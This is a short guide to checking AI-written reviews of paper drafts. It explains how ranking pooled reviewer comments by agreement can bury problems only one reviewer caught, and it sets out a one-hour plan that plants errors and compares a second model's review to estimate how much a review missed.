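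Pooling reviews produces a long list of comments, and the usual way of shortening it can remove what the extra reviews added. In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026), ten AI reviewers with different instructions each write 5 to 10 comments on a draft. The tool groups similar comments and ranks the groups partly by how many reviewers agree. This is a sensible way to move false alarms down the list, but it also moves down problems that only one reviewer noticed, and finding those is the main reason to use ten reviewers. The user should check the serious comments near the bottom before discarding them.

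### One long review and one hour

In an hour, a user can roughly estimate how much a review has missed and still have time to look for the most damaging problems. The following plan assumes that a new review takes only a few minutes.

1. Spend five minutes checking what the model received. Make sure that the figures, appendices and supplementary files were included, and look at the log if an agent wrote the review. Meanwhile, start a second review of the same document in a new conversation, with a model from a different company and no limit on the number of comments.
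2. Spend 15 minutes planting ten errors, five in each of two copies. Include a few contradictions, a few mistakes that only someone who knows the subject would notice, and two or three deletions. Give both copies to the model that wrote the original review, with the original prompt.
3. Spend 15 minutes on the original review's most serious comments. Search for the quotations and for anything the review calls missing. Cross out comments that are wrong.
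4. Spend ten minutes counting the planted errors that the model found, and reading the second review for serious problems that the first one missed.
5. Spend the last 15 minutes on the passages that the main conclusion depends on, especially those with no comment in either review. Redo one important calculation.

Planting ten errors gives only a rough answer. If the model finds two of them, it probably catches between 6% and 51% of such errors. If it finds six, the range is 31% to 83%, and if it finds nine, 60% to 98%. These ranges are narrow enough to identify a very poor review, but too wide to distinguish a fair one from a good one.

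The plan leaves out random sampling because an hour is too short for it. A careful reader might check ten passages in 15 minutes, and finding no problems in them would show only that the rate of problems is probably below 26%. That time is better used to check places where a mistake would change the conclusion.

If the model finds fewer than half of the planted errors, or the second review contains a serious and correct objection that the first lacks, the author should use the first review only as a list of things to fix. The document still needs a reviewer, preferably a person who knows the field.
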